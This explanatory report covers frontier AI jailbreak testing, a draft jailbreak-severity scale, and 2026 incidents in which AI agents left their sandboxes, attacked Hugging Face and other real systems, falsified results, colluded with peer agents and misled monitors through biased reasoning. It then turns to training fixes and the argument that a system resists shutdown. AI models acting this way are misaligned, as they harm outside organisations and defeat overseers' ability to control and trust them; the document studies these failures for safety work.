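The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works with leading companies to test their safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though they were taking longer to find. It tested the biology safeguards on two models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the earlier model took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the later one took over 7 hours and required a new technique.

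Progress was uneven. Biology was usually much better protected than other subjects, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes differences in robustness mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

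In Anthropic's tests, Cunningham and colleagues asked attackers to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a serious breach when a single technique got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Filter system | Attempts | Serious breaches | Running cost relative to first system |
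|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% |

The last three systems had so few breaches that the differences between them could be due to chance. Together, they had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. This comparison is approximate because the questions and bounties changed during the research. The fall in cost is much clearer.

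In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a technique that got the final system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But experts outside the bounty programme had used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers. In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

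AISI found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity filters on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, The Decoder reported. OpenAI updated the filters, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

GPT-5.6's filters caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases when OpenAI tested them on deliberately difficult examples. OpenAI also spent over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the best jailbreak it found let the model complete 83% of a set of hacking tasks. The safeguards cut that to 10%, and further fixes cut it to zero, but the zero applies only to that jailbreak.

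AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's skills intact. AISI had more help than a real attacker would, because it could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy, and see immediately what the filters had flagged. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

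In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes testing a cheaper kind of attack, in which software automatically combined common jailbreak techniques and tried them on four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Finding an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested cost $58.

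GPT-5.6 withstood a cheap automated attack but not attacks by experts with inside information. FAR.AI warns that its results do not certify that the model is safe, because it deliberately left out some known attacks and a skilled attacker could do better.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports Astra is also more robust in longer tasks. These gains came largely from training the model itself. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wanted.

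### Rating a jailbreak

A jailbreak may produce something that any search engine would find, or it may give an attacker expert help with a whole range of crimes. Anthropic argues that companies have no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments have none for deciding when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has drafted a scale with four criteria:

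- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different harmful tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The combined scores give a provisional level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero regardless of the other scores. Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

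Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposed scale for rating jailbreaks to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to rate security flaws. With a shared scale, a regulator could judge how serious a jailbreak is instead of knowing only that someone had found one. Anthropic says the technique Amazon reported gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models, which would put its score at or near zero. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system.

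A jailbreak's severity rating depends on when it is assessed. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been rated severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The scale rates a jailbreak against the tools already available, so weak safeguards on one model can also lower the rating of a jailbreak on another. If an attacker can get the same help from a poorly defended model for $58, jailbreaking a well-defended one adds little. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a regulator also needs to know how much help attackers can already get from all the available models together, which the scale does not measure.

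## What caused AI agents to break into outside systems in 2026

Filters and trained refusals mainly guard against people who misuse a model. In 2026, models also attacked outside organisations without being asked to. In July, OpenAI models under test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Claude models entered real outside systems during four of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Both companies later published long accounts of the causes.

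In every one of these tests, the model's task was to attack something. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to break into a practice target and bring back a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. Companies run such tests to learn what a model could do if someone misused it, so they turn off the filters that would normally block hacking. The test setup explains why the models were hacking, but not why they moved on to systems outside the exercise.

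### Tasks with no honest solution

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which gives a model a program with a known flaw and asks it to capture the flag by exploiting that flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task there as one that a model had solved before.

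The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that the longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. OpenAI had let some agents reason far longer than its products allow to measure their maximum skill. Persistence helps on hard tasks, but once an agent has tried every legitimate approach to an impossible task, only illegitimate ones are left.

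Two of Anthropic's incidents began after the model lost the target of its exercise. An internal research model worked as intended until the test software shut down its target after 24 hours. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by accident and tried eight times to end the task, but a fault kept it running. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that the model could stop without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started from the point where it lost its target. It gave up within ten turns in only 40% of the replays that started later, after it had spent some time considering whether the internet it could reach was real.

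### Cheating that training rewarded

OpenAI names reward hacking as a main cause. The main model involved was an internal research model. OpenAI searched the written reasoning from a training run that had contributed to this model and found that complex cheating became more common as the run went on. Agents looked for hidden files and scoring code and tested the limits of their tools. Some of this behavior earned rewards, so training reinforced it.

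In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set one. It took control of the computer, changed the time and earned the reward. The second task was faulty, and OpenAI says some faulty tasks are hard to avoid in such large training runs. The first message between agents, in May, also came from a training task that needed a file the agent could not reach.

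Before OpenAI's report, Willison (2026) suspected that training was the main cause of what went wrong. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed. It showed that the behaviour increased during training but did not compare the model with one trained without those rewards.

Anthropic came closer to testing the cause by running its models in its own simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that reward hacking in training can lead to such attacks, although ordinary training includes much less reward hacking than that version's training did.

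### A check that did not exist

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted those flags for full marks. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, although the version OpenAI was running made no such check.

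The agents then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues say the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Küsters had earlier said in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* that the purpose was to steal the answers, and OpenAI's own account also emphasises the search for solutions. The first explanation fits the timing better, because the agents already had the answers when the attack began. None of this effort raised their scores.

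The agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. In much of their reasoning, they treated this rule as a fact about scoring that they had to work around. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained falsified command results, though all the cases they found were small trials. When agents tampered with results, they reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer and only rarely tried to deceive people. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found the falsified results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them.

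### Orders from other agents

OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of communicating came from training in which models learn to share work through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate, and the training reinforced this too. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

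Rare behaviour matters more when agents can communicate. If just one agent among thousands sets up a message board, the others can use it once they find it.

Agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission. This resembles prompt injection, except that no attacker planted the instruction.

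Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. Reward hacking does not fully explain this, because such an agent gives up its own chance of a good score. Many of them had concluded that they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose. Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination to help "peers", even among agents that acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. Some agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in.

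### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's four incidents involved single models working alone in tests built by an outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and no prompt listed which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company had found the fourth case, called the first three closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Claude often described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed.

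In September the company withdrew that judgement. It had tested the stated belief that the systems were simulated by rerunning parts of the transcripts with changed evidence. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that outside companies then installed. Researchers stopped the transcript just before the model committed to this plan, added signs that the system was real, and had the model continue from that point many times. If the model was going ahead only because it believed the system was simulated, the new evidence should have made it go ahead less often.

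The evidence raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only telling the model outright that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of reruns. Anthropic calls this recklessness because the model kept pursuing its task even when that might do real harm.

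The company also found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified only 1% as coming from real systems. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model did not.

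Follow-up questions gave similar results. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 at one point how likely it was that its target was real, it estimated 5%. When they asked why it was continuing given that risk, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2%. Across all the cases where it acknowledged some possibility of harm and the researchers then asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgment 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

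Once the model had started on a course of action, it tended to continue. Reminding it which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

The other models had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of unmodified reruns and in 67% of reruns that included more evidence that the company was real. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read information and changed nothing. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

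The internal research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic found somewhat reassuring in July. But when researchers reran the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of backing off, half of the runs would still be going after about 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, some runs might never stop.

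### Re-enacting the incidents

Reruns begin with a transcript in which a model has already gone wrong. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see how often models go wrong from the start. One was a capture-the-flag task that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Others gave models ordinary technical jobs that they could not finish without testing or crossing the limits of a sandbox.

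| Model, older to newer | Severely harmful action, capture the flag (% of runs) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

In the first test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5, but no less often than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and there was no steady improvement in that test, but rates generally fell in the sandbox test.

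Like the results of Anthropic's other sandbox test, these figures are not rates for ordinary use, because an automated program was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had written that its surroundings were simulated. This was correct in the test, but a model that reasoned the same way in the real incidents was wrong.

### Two companies, two findings about training

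Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes and did not become more common. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training.

This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because the companies measured different things. OpenAI counted agents that probed their environment or communicated without permission, while Anthropic counted cases in which a model recognised a constraint and argued its way past it. A model could probe or communicate without permission more often without arguing past constraints more often. Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox, so the two accounts overlap.

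Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave out training tasks that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting a genuine obstacle, and that leaving them out probably contributed to the model's behaviour. It had trained one version of the model with the tasks and another without them. It released the second because staff found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazier. In a later comparison, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, and a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8.

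The incidents also differed in how the models got out and what they hid. OpenAI's agents broke through their isolation using previously unknown flaws, while Claude used a connection left open by mistake. In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no cooperation between agents.

### Missing safeguards and missed warnings

Both companies say the safeguards on their public products would have stopped much of this. OpenAI found its production instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although it improved that monitoring with hindsight. Anthropic says its filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of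 them.

One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the worst case. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%, so biased reasoning can mislead the monitor as well as the model.

People also missed warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the board again, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the breach.

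### What outsiders could examine

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly routine and that its technical report includes almost none of the models' reasoning, although the company's shorter article quotes some. Forlini notes that the report also omits the prompt the agents received, which makes it harder to judge how much the instructions contributed.

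The study by Wijk and colleagues is independent but narrow. OpenAI limited it to seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for the finding that cheating grew during training. The researchers could not run the main model. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on that model, and they could not rule out that its summaries were misleading.

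Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of its four incidents, but METR had apparently published no results by early December. A separate case has weakened the idea that configuration mistakes were the main problem. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later found severe overreach and dishonesty, including the model's use of fake identities to submit malicious code.

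XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better when Anthropic and the institute examined this case, but that the two disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training, or from models recognising that they are in a test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so that they can test the companies' explanations directly.

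## Training models to keep to the intent of a rule

The agents that attacked Hugging Face understood the rules of their exercise well enough to plan around them. Filters and sandboxes can block such plans, but developers also want models that don't make them. That requires changing which behavior training rewards and what models learn from those rewards.

### Repairing the score

The most direct remedy is to find the training tasks that reward cheating and fix them. Developers train models in large collections of environments, each made up of a task and the software that runs and scores it. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company returned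 to an earlier saved version of the model and changed the environments before continuing.

By spring, Anthropic was adding environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems ranging from scoring that could be exploited to tasks that didn't work. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

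All this happened before Anthropic disclosed its incidents in July. It then paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a classifier to detect attempts to break out of them. Most training had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic suspects that its repairs prevented worse incidents and that the flaws it missed contributed to the ones that occurred.

Beigi and colleagues found that closing one loophole leaves the others open. Hidden tests work better because the model cannot copy the expected answers into its program. But training reinforces whatever passes, so a hidden test that misses part of the task still leaves a loophole. For many jobs, such as summarising a dispute fairly, nobody knows how to write a complete test.

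Developers can also penalise cheating that a monitor detects, but this may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that avoids the penalty. The model still learns from the attempts the monitor flags, but the training program confines the resulting changes to a separate set of weights, which the developers remove afterwards. In the experiments, removing those weights could prevent even cheating that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. Perhaps detected and undetected cheating depend on much the same learned tendency. The researchers tested only small models and simple monitors, so the method may not work against a frontier model's more elaborate cheating.

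### An acceptable way to give up

Some training tasks are impossible because of a mistake, such as a missing file. Cheating is then the only way to score, unless the developer also rewards an honest report that the task cannot be done. Consider again the loophole from the earlier calculation, which is worth 0.9 − 1.9*c* points when checks catch a share *c* of attempts. If an honest report earns nothing, checks must catch about 47% of attempts before cheating stops paying. If the report earns *e* points, cheating stops paying once

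0.9 − 1.9*c* < *e*.

The developer can't make *e* large, because some of the model's tasks are hard but possible. If honest work succeeds 30% of the time, any *e* above 0.3 rewards giving up more than trying. With *e* at 0.3, checks still have to catch about 32% of the cheating. A better solution is to plant some tasks that the developer knows are impossible, and give a full point for reporting those and nothing for giving up on the rest. On the planted tasks, an honest report then scores higher than cheating, even with no checks.

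Anthropic regrets leaving out the training tasks that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting a genuine obstacle. But it also found that in 18.6% of the training episodes where Mythos 5 had argued its way past a constraint, the model had made up an excuse to give up. In one of those cases, it called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway.

The company now asks outside testers to confirm that a challenge has a solution before they run it. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies when somebody has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" may turn out to be false, and a model that finds a connection may conclude that the internet it sees is simulated.

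### Putting a limit on harm

Another approach keeps the imperfect reward and adds a separate measure of harm. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer looks for the policy π that

maximises E[R(π)] while keeping E[C(π)] ≤ *d*.

E means the average over many attempts, R is the total reward, C is the total cost (a measure of whatever the designer wants to limit), and *d* is the highest average cost the designer will accept. Training programs often turn the limit into a price, λ, and maximise

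E[R(π)] − λ(E[C(π)] − *d*).

They raise λ when average harm is above the limit and lower it when average harm is below, so the designer doesn't have to guess how much reward a unit of harm is worth. But a limit on the average still allows rare disasters. If the limit *d* is 0.01 per task, a model can cause harm of size 10 once in every thousand tasks and still meet it.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a simple version with a fixed penalty. A simulated robot works in a five-by-five grid containing a bin and four units of dirt. It earns reward for every cell that doesn't look dirty to a sensor, so covering dirt with a rug earns as much as removing it. A robot trained on the sensor reward alone delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt, and 2 points if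 it was still carrying dirt at the end, so covering dirt now lost a point overall. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units, and its final sensor score was 23, the same as before.

Osei proves that in this grid

sensor gain = dirt delivered + cost,

where the cost is 1 for each unit covered or still in the robot's hands at the end. Since dirt can stop looking dirty only if the robot covers it, delivers it or picks it up without delivering it, the cost captures exactly what the sensor gets wrong. With a hard cap of K on the cost, deliveries could never fall more than K short of the sensor gain. A robot that did nothing would also satisfy the cap.

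The guarantee holds only if Osei knew every way the robot could cheat and wrote the cost measure to cover them all. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, the sensor score would rise without adding to the measured cost, and the equation would fail. A cost measure is a second specification, and it can have gaps just as the first can.

Even in this tiny world, the fix was less complete than Osei suggests. The paper describes the final policy as free of both kinds of cheating, but its figures show a cost of 1 and no covering, so the robot must have ended the run holding dirt it never delivered. The training reward did not fully discourage this because the robot discounts future rewards by 5% per step, so a 2-point penalty 14 steps away counts for less than the point it gets for picking up dirt. The improvement also didn't come from the penalty alone, since half of each training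 batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the original level. Osei trained and tested the robot on only one layout.

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) applies a similar analysis to language-model agents. If breaking a safety rule gets more reward than keeping it, even after penalties, training can favour a model that treats the rule as an obstacle and ignores what the rule shows about its writers' intent. A model that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to respect rules only during safety training. Further training can also make the model less safe by making it better at evading its monitor.

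Baum's argument is about what training can favour, but actual training does not always favour it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for biased reasoning at several stages of reinforcement learning, the model's average score fell from about 4.4 to 1.7 on a ten-point scale where higher is worse. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better environments and more alignment training, but has only partly tested this explanation.

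### When cheating spreads

Flawed rewards that teach a model to cheat on programming tests can also lead it to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a pre-trained model about several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through further training on invented documents, and then trained it on real programming environments where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging research.

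In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open-weight models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, but the models learned to use them anyway under most training settings.

The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. The overall misbehaviour score, which combines several tests, was between 4% and 13% in the worst-affected runs of the two main versions. Much of this came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one model did in 65% of cases. On two sets of more general questions, the rates stayed below 8%. The largest model changed little. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models just memorised the three cheats available, and that more varied cheating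 would have led to wider misbehaviour.

The version of Claude Opus that attacked a simulated Hugging Face fits that suspicion. Anthropic had trained it on 80 real environments with known or suspected loopholes. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. The model had not behaved this badly before the extra training.

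The wording of the training prompt may change what a model learns from cheating. Normally, a model that cheats is going against what its users want, and reinforcing the cheating may strengthen a general tendency to do that. If the prompt says that exploiting the tests is acceptable, a model that exploits them is following instructions. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it prevented the wider misbehaviour even though the model still learned to cheat. Anthropic has also reported a case in which the training prompts asked for cheating and the model did not learn to cheat.

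Golechha and colleagues could not clearly reproduce the benefit of inoculation prompts. They tried six prompt wordings on their smallest model, which learned to cheat under all of them. In two of the tests, misbehaviour was highest with the inoculation prompts. Their training settings may have kept the wider misbehaviour low throughout, which would make differences between the prompts harder to see.

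### Teaching the answer or the reason

Training can also try to teach a model why an action is wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

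The researchers mainly blame gaps in the safety training of the time, which was mostly chats, with almost no examples of a model using tools. In an unfamiliar role, the model seems to have fallen back on what pre-training had taught it to expect of an AI, probably including science fiction plots. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
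|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had little effect by themselves, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the behaviour worked much better. In the advice examples, a user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

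In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Similar gains from training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on dilemmas like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate, broader audits, so a developer could lose a warning sign without making the model much safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The advice examples improved both the test score and the audit results.

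Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, and most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models. Seven months later, their Anthropic colleague Lindsey was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training had narrow effects.

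Some evidence suggests that training fixes can work beyond the cases they were developed on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks already measured all ten problems, whereas Anthropic, before its incidents, had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real.

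### Fixed rules or judgement

A developer can give a model fixed rules or train it to judge what a situation calls for. If a rule forbids publishing software outside the test network, anyone with the logs can check whether the model obeyed. But the rule does not cover emailing the software to a stranger. A model with good judgement would see that doing so defeats the rule's purpose. However, an inspector would have more trouble proving that the model's judgement was good than checking that it obeyed a rule.

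A model that relies on judgement can also rationalise doing something wrong. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. Rules don't remove this danger, because a model still has to interpret them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model reasoned that publishing a package to a software registry wasn't really "attacking" the registry. But when a rule is written down, a reviewer can compare that excuse with the wording.

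Most developers combine fixed rules with judgement. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes OpenAI's specification as more rule-based and Anthropic's as more character-based, but OpenAI's also includes defaults that depend on context. Kutasov and colleagues taught judgement alongside respect for rules. Their most effective prompt for producing examples told the model to work openly within established rules, argue against unjust ones and leave the final decision to people. They consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one known jailbreak. The evidence favours fixed rules where a violation would be serious and easy to recognise, and teaching the model reasons for the many cases that nobody can list.

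Checking a model's judgement is likely to become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Golechha and colleagues found that some of their models wrote as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. Reviewers who read that reasoning would wrongly think the model had solved the problem honestly.

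### Habits that outlast a model

Developers write these documents for the near future. OpenAI aims its specification at models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to make important changes to its constitution. But Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the behaviour developers choose now may persist in much more powerful models.

One reason a model's specification can be hard to change is that companies train new models partly on the output of older ones. Forethought cites experiments in which a model passed on an intention to its successor even after researchers had removed every example of the older model acting on it. Companies have also tested the current specification in billions of conversations, and rewriting it would mean getting many departments to agree again. Customers build software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. The public may also come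 to expect some behaviour, such as political impartiality, and object if it disappears, a form of inertia that could be useful.

Forethought concedes developers can probably change a specific, easily noticed behaviour by training on examples of the opposite. Broad attitudes, plausibly including a tendency to explain away inconvenient rules, would be harder to change. The argument is mostly a forecast, and nobody has measured how much behaviour persists over many generations of models. If the forecast is right, rules written for short conversations could end up governing agents that work for weeks.

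Forethought recommends preparing training data and tests for alternative behaviour in advance. It also advises developers to take special care when models gain a new role, before habits have formed. Agents, for example, still have no settled way of treating people who are not their users. Forethought notes that when Claude runs a vending machine, it may give an overly generous deal to a customer who asks nicely, or bargain extremely hard.

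## Whether an AI system has reason to accept being switched off

Developers have particular reason to settle early how a model responds when somebody tries to stop it. A loophole or a faulty sandbox does limited damage if people can switch the model off and start again. But according to an old argument, a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

### You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead

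The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated it as the "instrumental convergence" thesis. An instrumental goal is one that helps a system reach some other goal. Bostrom's list includes a system acquiring resources, keeping its current goals and staying in operation, because each helps with a wide range of final goals.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it succeeds 90% of the time if nobody interferes. If there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, its chance of success falls to 72%. Disabling the switch first would restore the 90%, so the robot has reason to do it even if it has no fear of death. The same reasoning applies if the goal is curing a disease.

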